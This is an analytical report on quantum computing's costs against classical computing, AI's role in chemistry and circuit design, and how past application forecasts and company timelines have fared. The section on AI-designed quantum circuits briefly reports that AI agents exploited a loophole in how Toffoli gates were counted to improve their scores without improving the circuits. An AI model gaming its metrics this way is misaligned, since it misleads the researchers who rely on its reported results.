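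In November 2026, Koh and colleagues calculated how much computing some chemistry problems need. They ran classical programs on 26 benchmark problems, all models of molecules containing iron, molybdenum or ruthenium. For seven of them, they also estimated the running time on a fault-tolerant trapped-ion machine. Where a classical calculation had not converged, they extrapolated how much more computation it needed.

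Their classical price is $0.04125 per core-hour, Amazon's rate for a 192-core server. Their quantum price is $7,000 an hour, Amazon's rate for exclusive use of a 36-qubit IonQ machine. That price strongly favors quantum computing, because the seven calculations need between 4 and 18 million physical qubits. Even so, classical computing was cheaper for six of the seven.

| System | Quantum running time | Break-even price per hour |
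|---|---|---|
| Ruthenium catalyst, 100 orbitals | 4.8 days | about $0.11 |
| Cluster of four iron atoms, 36 orbitals | 1.04 days | about $170 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, 150 orbitals | 8.7 days | up to $1,388 |
| FeMo-co, 76 orbitals | 1.38 days | $721 to $12,114 |

For the four-iron cluster, the quantum calculation takes 25 hours, so a break-even price of $170 an hour implies a classical cost of about $4,250, or 103,000 core-hours. At $7,000 an hour, the quantum calculation costs $175,000, about 41 times as much. These figures assume a perfect starting state. If the starting state has a weight of one half in the ground state, the quantum computer needs two runs on average, and the break-even price falls to $85 an hour.

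The quantum computer could still be faster. To finish in 25 hours, a chemist would need about 4,100 classical cores, or 22 of Amazon's servers. Koh and colleagues suggest that urgency could justify a high price, and mention COVID Moonshot, an urgent programme to find a single treatment. But a chemist could also rent 44 servers and finish in half the time for roughly the same money, as long as the work divides well among them.

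FeMo-co is the exception. Whether a quantum computer would be cheaper for it depends on whether chemists accept a classical answer that relies on extrapolation. At the same prices, one quantum run costs about $232,000. The January 2026 classical calculation, which used extrapolation, took 2.8 million core-hours, which would cost about $116,000. Avoiding the extrapolation would take an estimated 4.1 billion core-hours, or $169 million.

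The real rent is unknown. At $7,000 an hour, a machine rented out around the clock would earn $61 million a year. If it cost $1 billion (an invented figure), earning back that price would take 16 years, before counting power, staff and repairs. Castaldo and Reiher expect cooling to use more energy than the computation itself, and they conclude that nobody can yet put a definite figure on the full cost.

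### When the classical reference is wrong

A break-even price is only as reliable as the classical calculation behind it. Besides the 31.8 mHa error in a published energy for cytochrome P450, Koh and colleagues found errors of 22.1 and about 7 mHa for two other models of the enzyme, also far above chemical accuracy. All three models are smaller than the 58-orbital one in the price comparison.

For the model with the largest error, Koh and colleagues made five runs with a standard orbital ordering and a random starting guess, and all five settled on the wrong state. When they changed the ordering, the starting guess or both, all 15 runs found the right one. Coupled cluster, a much simpler method, had already given an energy about 31 mHa lower than the published value, which was a warning sign.

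Errors like these can make a molecule look too hard for classical computers when the real problem is a badly set up program. A buyer could then pay for a quantum computer to solve a problem that a classical computer could have solved with a better starting guess. Koh and colleagues recommend checking that two independently tuned methods agree to within chemical accuracy.

### Whether computing is the bottleneck

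A cheaper or better calculation is worth little if something else holds up the project. Babbush and colleagues make this argument about drug discovery. Chemists can already generate plenty of candidate molecules. The slow part is finding out whether one is safe and works in people, which takes expensive clinical trials that most candidates fail.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and six months of that goes on calculations. Making the calculations instantaneous would shorten the project by only 5 per cent.

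The best reply is that better calculations could improve the choice of which drugs enter trials. Shirobokov and colleagues point out that understanding how cytochrome P450 enzymes react with a drug helps predict how fast the body clears it and whether it leaves toxic by-products. Suppose each drug's trials cost $100 million and one drug in ten succeeds, so each approved drug costs $1 billion in trials. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in eight, they would save $200 million per approved drug, enough to rent a quantum computer at $7,000 an hour for more than three years.

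The argument depends on whether more accurate energies would change which drugs enter trials. A P450 energy is used to calculate a reaction rate, which then goes into a model of the liver, and each step adds errors. Castaldo and Reiher write that there are hardly any chemical problems in which a single very accurate calculation makes the key difference. The argument is sound in principle, but it needs an estimate of how many failed trials better energies would have prevented.

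### Uses that could run out

Even a valuable use may not last if the problem has a limited number of hard cases. Babbush and colleagues distinguish such problems from those with an endless supply of unrelated hard cases.

The Hubbard model has a limited number of cases worth computing, because its behaviour depends mainly on how strongly the electrons repel each other and how many there are per site. A grid of 20 values for each has 400 points. At 28 hours per point, the time estimated earlier for one accurate quench, a quantum computer would finish the grid in about 15 months. A classical machine-learning model could then fill in the values between the points, though it would need extra points near phase transitions, where the behaviour changes abruptly. FeMo-co is similar, because chemists care about a limited number of its structures.

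Chemists already do something like this with classical computers, using a few very accurate energies to correct many faster, less accurate ones. Researchers don't yet know whether a model trained on quantum results would generalise well enough. Such a model is more likely to fail for drugs, since each new molecule can react with an enzyme in a new way.

Code-breaking can't run out of new problems in this way. There are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible 2,048-bit RSA keys, and knowing the factors of a million of them doesn't help factor the next. Babbush and colleagues list other problems like this, including finding a hidden signal in noise, decoding certain error-correcting codes and DQI's polynomial problem. They expect the quantum advantage on these to be permanent, which would benefit a company that rents out quantum computers.

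Most of the problems on that list have no known use, and code-breaking is losing its targets as users switch encryption methods. Classical models might eventually learn to do the useful simulations. Those simulations still have value, but an investor should expect some of the demand to be temporary.

### AI as a rival

Three kinds of AI compete with quantum computers in chemistry, and they differ in how much they depend on accurate data:

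- **Machine-learned force fields** predict the energy of a group of atoms from their positions, after training on many earlier calculations. Castaldo and Reiher expect them to replace density functional theory soon as the standard tool for large projects.
- **Learned density functionals** keep density functional theory but use a neural network for the part of the energy that it has to approximate. They also need accurate energies to train on.
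- **Neural wavefunctions** use a network to represent the quantum state itself. The program adjusts the network until the energy is as low as possible, so it needs no training data.

Castaldo and Reiher want quantum computers to supply training data for force fields and learned functionals, so these methods could create demand for quantum computers as well as compete with them. One energy for the 58-orbital P450 model takes 21 hours and, at Koh and colleagues' prices, costs about $146,000. A thousand would cost $146 million and keep one machine busy for more than two years. The idea becomes practical only if quantum calculations get much cheaper or a few dozen energies are enough.

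Neural wavefunctions compete more directly with quantum computers, because they can be applied to a hard molecule that nobody has solved before. The classical FeMo-co calculation that Honghui Shang and colleagues reported in November 2026 combined a neural wavefunction with quantum Monte Carlo. At Amazon's price per core-hour, it would cost about $56,000, a quarter of the quantum run's price, although the supercomputer's cores are not directly comparable with Amazon's. But these methods can be unreliable. In the April study of FeMo-co, one network reached a low energy with the wrong magnetic structure.

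### AI as a designer of quantum circuits

AI also reduces the resources that quantum calculations need. Besides the fusion calculation, Shirobokov and colleagues used their AI agents on four other problems. The agents relied on proofs because no existing machine can run most of these circuits. The table gives the reductions in the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates.

| Calculation | Saving over the best earlier circuit |
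|---|---|
| Arcsine function, used for loading data | more than 290-fold |
| Fusion stopping power | 11.8-fold |
| Light-driven reaction with 47 nuclei and 187 electrons | 8.2-fold |
| Cytochrome P450, 58 orbitals | 2.5-fold |

The teams shared proven results on a wiki and debated unproven ideas at scheduled conferences. On the three scientific applications, about 39 per cent of the improvement came from ideas that crossed between teams. The agents also found loopholes, such as ways to exploit how the rules counted Toffoli gates without improving the circuit, so the researchers had to tighten the rules.

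Even with these large savings, the calculations remain long. Simulating one femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) of the light-driven reaction still takes up to about 10¹¹ T gates. At 10 microseconds per gate, that many gates would take about 12 days, and such reactions usually last tens of femtoseconds or more. Shirobokov and colleagues say that early fault-tolerant machines would need further savings of several orders of magnitude.

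Other groups are doing similar work. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, Crichigno and Flammia (2026) used agents on three steps in preparing quantum simulations for real hardware, with an exact checker for every result. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026) describes a search for subroutines that use fewer resources, including the decoding step in DQI, and notes that another group had independently worked on many of the same subroutines.

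### Whether AI can find new algorithms and uses

In December 2025, Babbush and colleagues judged that AI was "not yet broadly capable" of the creative leaps that most new quantum algorithms require. They thought it better suited to finding uses for known algorithms, because a model trained on text from many fields can identify, say, a genomics problem with the same structure as a known quantum speedup. They reported early success with an internal tool based on Google's Gemini.

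The first half of that judgement is now out of date. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a new classical algorithm, and both results needed new ideas.

AI has also started to contribute ideas to quantum algorithms. Shirobokov and colleagues' agents invented a way for Grover's search to use several queries at once when there are several right answers. Their circuit holds a superposition of whole sets of candidates and steers it towards the set that contains every answer. It needs up to 2.57 times fewer rounds than earlier methods, but the speedup is still quadratic. *From Meta Idea to Advanced Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a family of quantum algorithms that people and AI discovered together.

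The search for uses has produced less. *QuantumMind* (2026) presents an AI system that proposes quantum speedups and checks each one against fixed requirements, such as how the data gets in and what comes out. The system scored 17.3 points above the best alternative on 582 tasks, but the score measures the quality of the proposals, not whether anyone would use them. As of early December 2026, no AI system seems to have found a super-quadratic speedup for a new problem that someone needs solved.

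### Classical replacements found by AI

AI could also remove quantum advantages by finding better classical algorithms. The most important test so far is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the algorithms that refuted it can count the solutions to a satisfiability problem, and simulating a quantum circuit reduces to this kind of counting.

Meichanetzidis, Laakkonen and colleagues at Quantinuum and MIT worked out the consequences in *Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026). The number of variables in the counting problem grows with the number of gates as well as qubits, so for a circuit on n qubits, the new method beats storing all the amplitudes only if the number of gates grows more slowly than n√(log n). For 1,400 qubits, that is roughly 4,500 gates, ignoring constant factors, while breaking RSA takes billions of gates. Shor's algorithm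 and most quantum simulations are therefore unaffected.

Until October, the best known running time for 3-SAT, in theory, came from a quantum walk that sped up a classical search quadratically. The new classical algorithms are faster for large enough problems, but this changes nothing in practice. Meichanetzidis and colleagues cite an estimate that, on hard random problems, the new algorithms beat brute force only when there are more than 2 to the power of 550 billion variables.

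A counting algorithm that ran in quasi-polynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time, would rule out exponential quantum speedups. Few experts would expect such an algorithm, because it would also overturn other widely held beliefs in complexity theory, but the autumn's results give them less reason than before to be confident that none exists.

For chemistry, smaller improvements matter more, because they change the break-even price directly. The AI-designed P450 circuit needs about a fifth as many qubits times T gates as the published circuit used in Koh and colleagues' estimate. If the running time also fell fivefold, the break-even price would rise fivefold, to at most about $7,000 an hour. That would match Koh and colleagues' reference price only if classical methods stopped improving. Chemists can use a better classical program immediately, but they can't run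 the quantum circuit until there is a machine with millions of qubits.

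## How earlier lists and forecasts have turned out

Any estimate of what a quantum computer will be worth depends on forecasts of which uses will work and when a large enough machine will exist. People have made both kinds of forecast since the 1980s, so there is a record to check.

### How to score a list

Scoring a list means recording its date, each use it names, the predicted arrival date for that use, and what happened. For each use that hasn't arrived, the record also includes the reason. Five reasons cover nearly every case: the speedup was too small, ordinary data took too long to load, a classical method did better, nobody needed the answer, or no quantum computer can run the calculation yet.

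In 1996 Lov Grover presented his quantum algorithm as a fast way to search a database. To find one customer's record among a billion, it needs about 25,000 rounds. Each round consults all the records in superposition, so the machine must first load all billion of them. If the records are in alphabetical order, an ordinary program finds the customer in about 30 comparisons. Grover's algorithm is still useful in theory for problems where a short program can test each candidate, but database search, the use named in the title of his paper, failed because the data must be loaded first and the speedup is too small.

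A proposed use can be sound but arrive later than forecast, so timing and soundness need separate scores. The soundness scores in the table below are based on Google's 2025 review by Babbush and colleagues. A use is "sound" if the review gives a resource estimate for a real problem of that kind. It has "no case" if people still propose it but the review doesn't connect any speedup larger than quadratic to a real problem. It is "gone" if it no longer appears on current lists. Google has a stake in quantum computing, but its review is stricter than most of the lists.

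### Nine lists since 1982

The oldest entries had no dates. Feynman proposed simulating quantum physics in 1982, and Shor's code-breaking algorithm followed in 1994, two years before Grover's.

D-Wave was the first company to present applications as ready for use. In February 2007 it demonstrated a 16-qubit machine, which it called the first commercial quantum computer, by matching molecules in a database and working out a seating plan. In 2014 researchers tested a later D-Wave machine, with up to 503 qubits, on random problems well suited to its hardware. They found no clear speedup, according to *Google Quantum AI's Quest for Error-Corrected Quantum Computers* (AbuGhanem, 2024).

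In *Commercialize Quantum Technologies in Five Years*, published in *Nature*, Google researchers Mohseni, Read and colleagues (2017) set out opportunities for investors. The early uses they had in mind were simulation, optimisation and sampling.

IBM made three forecasts between March 2018 and December 2020, all by Arvind Krishna or under his leadership. He ran its research division and later became chief executive. In March 2018, *Changing the Way the World Works* (Krishna, 2018) introduced five technologies that IBM expected to reshape business within five years. One was quantum computing, which IBM said professionals would use widely "to solve problems once considered unsolvable", giving chemistry as its example, as WRAL TechWire reported. In May 2019 Krishna said that batteries could last "a thousand times longer" and aircraft could become lighter, and that these uses would be "solved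 in a few years", according to Inside Quantum Technology's *IBM Exec Predicts Quantum Computers Will Become Mainstream in Five Years* (2019). By December 2020 the list had grown to medicine, materials science, weather forecasting and financial modelling. *Quantum computing could reach the market by 2023, says IBM CEO* (Morris, 2020) reported that clients could benefit as soon as 2023.

The last list comes from researchers with no product to sell. *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* (2020) names optimisation, simulation and code-breaking as the most anticipated uses and calls machine learning more speculative.

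| List | Use | Due | Score in December 2026 | Main reason it hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman, 1982 | Simulating quantum physics | No date | Sound | No machine yet |
| Shor, 1994 | Code-breaking | No date | Sound | No machine yet |
| Grover, 1996 | Database search | No date | Gone | Data loading, small speedup |
| D-Wave, 2007 | Matching molecules in a database | At launch | Gone | Better classical methods |
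| D-Wave, 2007 | Seating plans | At launch | No case | Better classical methods |
| Google, 2017 | Simulation | 2022 | Sound, late | No machine yet |
| Google, 2017 | Optimisation | 2022 | No case | Better classical methods |
| Google, 2017 | Sampling | 2022 | Gone | No customer |
| IBM, 2018 | Chemistry | 2023 | Sound, late | No machine yet, better classical methods |
| IBM, 2019 | Better batteries, lighter aircraft | "A few years" | Sound for batteries, late | No machine yet |
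| IBM, 2020 | Medicine | 2023 | Sound, late | No machine yet |
| IBM, 2020 | Materials science | 2023 | Sound, late | No machine yet |
| IBM, 2020 | Weather forecasting | 2023 | No case | Data loading |
| IBM, 2020 | Financial modelling | 2023 | No case | Small speedup |
| *Forecasting timelines*, 2020 | Simulation | No date | Sound | No machine yet |
| *Forecasting timelines*, 2020 | Code-breaking | No date | Sound | No machine yet |
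| *Forecasting timelines*, 2020 | Optimisation | No date | No case | Better classical methods |
| *Forecasting timelines*, 2020 | Machine learning | No date | No case | Data loading |

Nine of the 18 entries are sound, six have no case and three are gone. None of the 11 entries with a date became a practical use by that date.

Half the entries are sound, but those nine repeat two ideas, simulation and code-breaking, that were both public by 1994. Broad entries also hold up more easily than specific ones. "Simulating quantum physics" covers everything from magnets to medicines, so almost any progress supports it, while the claim that a battery will last a thousand times longer can be proved wrong. With such a battery, a phone that now needs charging every day would run for almost three years, and the resource estimates for cathodes don't suggest a gain of that size.

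Sound entries sometimes came with bad examples. In 2020 Krishna told a Fortune conference that no conventional supercomputer, however big, could be used to understand penicillin or caffeine. No classical computer can store caffeine's exact quantum state, but coupled cluster, a classical method, already gives accurate energies for ordinary molecules like caffeine, which has 24 atoms.

### What people dropped and what they added

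Database search and molecule matching disappeared without any announcement and are not among the uses in McKinsey's 2026 report. Google, by contrast, openly rejected random circuit sampling as a use in its 2025 review.

Applications usually stay on the lists even when there is no case for them, though. *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment* (Becker, 2026) reports that company heads such as Subodh Kulkarni of Rigetti were still talking about weather forecasting and finance as applications. Customers had responded to the calculations earlier. Troyer told Gent in 2023 that companies had shrunk or closed their quantum teams, particularly in finance.

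Researchers added some other uses to the list after they already had the method. The clearest example is certified random numbers, a scheme that grew out of an experiment with no application. X-ray spectra of battery materials and the stopping power of fusion fuel are also missing from the older lists. They are better entries than "materials science" because each is a specific quantity that somebody wants to know, but they are still simulation. Certified random numbers are the only addition outside simulation and code-breaking that comes close to practical use.

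*Myths around quantum computation before full fault tolerance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds no proven exponential speedup for a complete application in machine learning, optimisation, chemistry or materials that would guarantee substantial commercial value. It also predicts that fault-tolerant machines will produce useful heuristics, and describes simulation of systems far from equilibrium as promising for industry.

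### IBM's moving date

IBM's forecasts are the best test of timing, because the same person has made them since 2018.

| Krishna's forecast | What would happen | Due |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Mainstream use | 2023 |
| May 2019 | Mainstream use | 2024 |
| December 2020 | Clients could benefit | From 2023 |
| March 2025 | "Something remarkable" | 2028 to 2030 |
| July 2026 | A measurable effect on IBM's revenue and profit | 2028 or 2029 |

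The 2025 forecast comes from The Quantum Insider's *IBM CEO Sees 'Something Remarkable' Happening in Quantum* (2025) and the latest from PYMNTS's *IBM CEO Foresees Quantum Computing Growth by 2029*. Other people at IBM gave similar timelines. Norishige Morimoto, who ran its Tokyo laboratory, expected to commercialise quantum computers within three to five years (Jeffrey, *IBM VP says quantum computer commercialization coming in next 3-5 years*, 2019). Outside IBM, an expert panel in San Francisco expected important applications within five years (Axios, *Quantum computing edges toward mainstream*, 2018).

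Between March 2018 and July 2026, a little over eight years, IBM's date moved back by five to six years. If it kept slipping at that rate, the promised revenue would arrive around 2034. This estimate is rough because the promise also changed. In 2018 it was about customers solving problems, and in 2020 Krishna put the benefit to clients in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The date given in 2026 is for revenue in IBM's own accounts, which is a much easier target to meet. In May 2026 Krishna still described quantum computing as not yet commercial, according to Arab News' *IBM sets out AI business blueprint with quantum in sight* (2026).

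IBM's hardware forecasts were much better. Its 2020 roadmap promised chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and it delivered all three. Practical uses didn't follow, because they depended more on error rates and program length than on the number of qubits. IBM's record on chips is therefore a reason to take its 2029 date for a fault-tolerant machine seriously, but it is little help in predicting whether customers will benefit from that machine.

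IBM's 2018 prediction that lattice cryptography would become important did better than its quantum computing prediction from the same year. Lattice cryptography is a family of encryption methods that should resist quantum computers, and in 2024 NIST adopted lattice methods that IBM researchers had helped to design. But IBM's claim that no computer could ever crack lattice cryptography was too strong. Quantum Pirates reports that in 2026 an Anthropic AI system halved the effective key strength of HAWK, another lattice-based scheme that NIST was considering, in about 60 hours of mostly autonomous work.

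### Forecasts of economic value

Consultants usually forecast an amount of money, which is harder to check than a forecast of a particular use. In 2018 BCG published a report for executives covering the next five to ten years, a period that ends in 2028. In 2024 the firm cut its estimate of what noisy machines would be worth to their users but kept its long-term forecast.

McKinsey's forecast, by contrast, has risen. In 2023 it expected up to $1.3 trillion of value by 2035 in four industries. Its 2026 figure for the same year is up to $2.7 trillion worldwide. The two estimates differ somewhat in scope, but the figure roughly doubled in three years in which no deployed application appeared. Both figures are upper limits, so any smaller amount, including zero, would be consistent with them.

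McKinsey's forecast for sales of quantum computing itself can be proved wrong because it has a lower limit. In 2025 the firm forecast sales of $28 billion to $72 billion for 2035, and a year later it changed the range to $43 billion to $71 billion. It raised the lower limit because companies had become more willing to spend, which is evidence of demand for the technology but not of results. McKinsey puts 2025 revenue at just over $1 billion and expects as much as $4.4 billion in 2028. From $4.4 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 40 to 50 per cent a year for seven years to reach the 2035 range.

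If both 2035 figures are annual, customers would gain between $38 and $63 for every dollar they spent on quantum computing. A ratio that high would require many working applications, but very little investment goes into finding them. According to Allianz's *Cracking finance*, about 97 per cent of investment pays for machines and under 1 per cent for applications. Start-ups raised $12.6 billion in 2025, so applications received less than about $126 million.

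### How the sceptics have done

Sceptics should be judged by the same test. A prediction that nothing useful will happen by a given year is usually right by default, so the sceptic's reasons matter as much as the date.

| Sceptic | Forecast | Due | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyakonov, 2014 | The gap between theory and experiment will not close soon | No date | Right about use, largely wrong about experiments |
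| Preskill, 2017 | No confidence in commercial value for five to ten years | 2022 to 2027 | Right so far |
| US National Academies, 2019 | Nobody will break RSA-2048 within a decade | 2029 | On course |
| Troyer, 2023 | Only problems with little data and exponential speedups will be practical | No date | Right so far, perhaps too hopeful about chemistry |
| Painter, 2023 | A useful fault-tolerant machine is at least a decade away | End of 2033 | Not yet due |
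| LeCun, 2023 | Doubtful that anyone can build a useful machine | No date | Impossible to score |

Dyakonov called the outlook "extremely doubtful" in *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014) and complained of a "tremendous gap" between careless theory and rudimentary experiments. Twelve years later, quantum computers still have no practical use. But experimenters now show logical errors falling steeply as error-correcting codes get larger, which a reader of the 2014 article would not have expected.

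The physicist John Preskill made the best-judged forecast. In a December 2017 keynote to a business audience, published as Preskill (2018), he was confident that quantum computers would have a large effect on society over the coming decades, but not that they would have commercial value in the next five to ten years. Three months later, IBM promised mainstream use by 2023. Preskill's statement that he lacked confidence was a weak claim, but it was the right advice for companies.

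The sceptics' reasons have mostly held up. Troyer and his co-authors ruled out uses with small speedups or large amounts of data, and no later result has reversed any of those exclusions. Troyer may have been too optimistic about chemistry, however. He counted it among the areas with an exponential speedup, but the classical FeMo-co calculation and the work of Lee and colleagues have since made that less certain.

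Oskar Painter, who ran quantum hardware at Amazon, told Gent in December 2023 that a machine running billions of gates on thousands of qubits was at least a decade away. IBM plans a machine with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates for 2033. Painter, the sceptic, and IBM, the optimist, therefore gave nearly the same date for similar machines, but they disagreed about what would be useful before then.

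### Comparing the forecasts of 2026

Almost everyone who publishes a forecast has something to gain from it.

| Forecast | Who gains if people believe it |
|---|---|
| Krishna: IBM revenue in 2028 or 2029, a trillion dollars of value by the end of the 2030s | IBM, which sells quantum computers and access to them |
| McKinsey: up to $2.7 trillion by 2035 | McKinsey, which advises companies on new technology |
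| S&P Global: 67 per cent of IT decision-makers expect material value within three years | Vendors, and S&P Global, which sells research on the market |
| Global Risk Institute survey: a 28 to 49 per cent chance of a code-breaking machine within ten years | evolutionQ, which helps run the survey and sells protection against quantum attacks |
| *Quantum Horizon*: a one-in-six chance of such a machine by 2035, and about 60 per cent by 2050 | No obvious beneficiary |

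Krishna made the July forecast on the day IBM announced its advantage results. The Quantum Insider reported that he was also answering investors' concerns after IBM's share price fell. IBM could meet its revenue target by selling machine time, software and consulting even if no customer ever got a better answer than a classical computer gives. *Quantum computing for data science* (2023) describes an economic model in which a company can profit from making quantum computers without any computational advantage, partly because it creates a new market.

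The trillion dollars, by contrast, is value that customers would have to gain. The chemistry calculations with the clearest value need longer programs than breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, and at least as many logical qubits. *Quantum Horizon* gives only about a 30 per cent chance that a machine able to break such keys will exist by 2040. McKinsey expects up to 2.7 times as much value as Krishna does, and expects it several years sooner.

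S&P Global's *Momentum meets innovation* (2026) surveyed buyers and found that 67 per cent expect material business value within three years, and 35.8 per cent expect it in one to three years. If both figures are right, about 31 per cent expect value within a year or think they already have it, which the evidence on deployed applications doesn't support. Respondents also ranked cost (42 per cent) and lack of skills (34 per cent) above immature hardware (24 per cent) as obstacles, though for most uses in this market the order should be reversed.

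Experts are better placed to judge the hardware. Since 2019 the Global Risk Institute has asked them how likely it is that someone will build a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a day. Each expert chooses a range, and the published figures use the lower and upper ends. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* (Global Risk Institute, 2023) gives the upper estimate for the next ten years as 27 per cent in 2022 and 31 per cent in 2023. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives 34 per cent for 2024.

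Those rises probably come from the way the question is asked rather than from growing optimism. Each survey asks about the next ten years, so the period ends a year later each time, and the answer should rise even if nobody changes their mind. In 2024 the upper estimate was 14 per cent for five years and 34 per cent for ten, a difference of about four points for each extra year. The rises in 2023 and 2024 were four and three points.

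In the 2025 survey, the upper estimate jumped 15 points to 49 per cent and the lower one rose from 19 to 28 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. The panel shrank from 32 experts to 26, which may explain some of the change, but *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, 2025) reports that the respondents themselves thought the timeline had accelerated. The large cuts in qubit estimates that year gave them good reason to think so.

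*Quantum Horizon* combines surveys of this kind with a model of hardware growth. The surveys give dates of about 2038 to 2040 and the model gives about 2052, so the combined forecast has two peaks. Its one-in-six chance by 2035 falls to about 8 per cent if the surveys get a quarter of the weight and rises to about 24 per cent if they get three-quarters.

These figures cover only code-breaking, but the same survey series has also included a question about commercial applications. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (2024) reports that more than half of the experts who answered put the chance of such applications within five years, on machines too small to break codes, at about 50 per cent or more. Some experts gave no opinion, and those who did may have been more hopeful. The five-year period ends by about the end of 2028, close to IBM's date, though the 2018 panel had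 also said five years.

### Whether mathematics finds its uses late

Optimists can accept this record and still argue that mathematics often becomes useful long after its discovery. Babbush and colleagues cite the fast Fourier transform and number theory as examples. Number theory is the stronger one. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy took pride in how useless it was, and in 1977 it became the basis of RSA encryption.

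The fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, is a weaker example because it had uses from the start. Carl Friedrich Gauss devised a version of it around 1805 to calculate the orbits of asteroids. James Cooley and John Tukey published the modern version in 1965, when scientists already wanted it for jobs such as detecting nuclear tests from seismic records. People later used it much more widely, including in audio, images and mobile phones.

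Both examples also suffer from selection bias, because people remember the mathematics that became useful and forget the rest. Dyakonov made this point in 2014 about inventions that sceptics had once dismissed, noting that even more ideas never worked. A fair test requires choosing the sample before looking at the outcomes.

Google's review gives a representative list of 15 abstract quantum algorithms and results with larger than quadratic speedups. Two of them, universal quantum simulation and a general method that includes Shor's factoring algorithm, have a well-developed real-world use. Both uses were known by the time the algorithms were found. Feynman wanted to simulate physics before anyone had an algorithm for it, and code-breaking was the obvious use of Shor's algorithm from the day he announced it.

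The other 13 have no established practical use. The five oldest, which include HHL and the adiabatic algorithm behind quantum annealing, have a combined age of about 120 years. The absence of late uses in that time is compatible with any rate up to about 2.5 per cent a year for each algorithm. At 2.5 per cent, the chance that someone finds a use for a given algorithm in the next decade would be about one in five. The sample is small and the true rate could be close to zero, so this record doesn't refute the analogy with number theory, but the analogy gives little reason for confidence.

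A better argument for abstract work is that one algorithm can lead to another. Daniel Simon's 1994 algorithm solves an artificial problem and still has no use of its own, but it inspired Shor's algorithm within months.

Another reply, which doesn't depend on history, comes from NASA's quantum team. They argued in *From Ansätze to Z-gates* (2019) that most successful classical algorithms are heuristics found by trial, and that researchers couldn't try out quantum heuristics until they had hardware. On this view, it would be odd if the only useful quantum algorithms were those with proofs. Since 2019 researchers have tried many heuristics on noisy machines without finding a practical use, but those machines could run only short programs. The argument can be tested once people can run millions of gates on a few hundred logical qubits, which IBM promises for 2029. If several years of experiments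 on such machines produced no useful heuristic, the argument would be much weaker.
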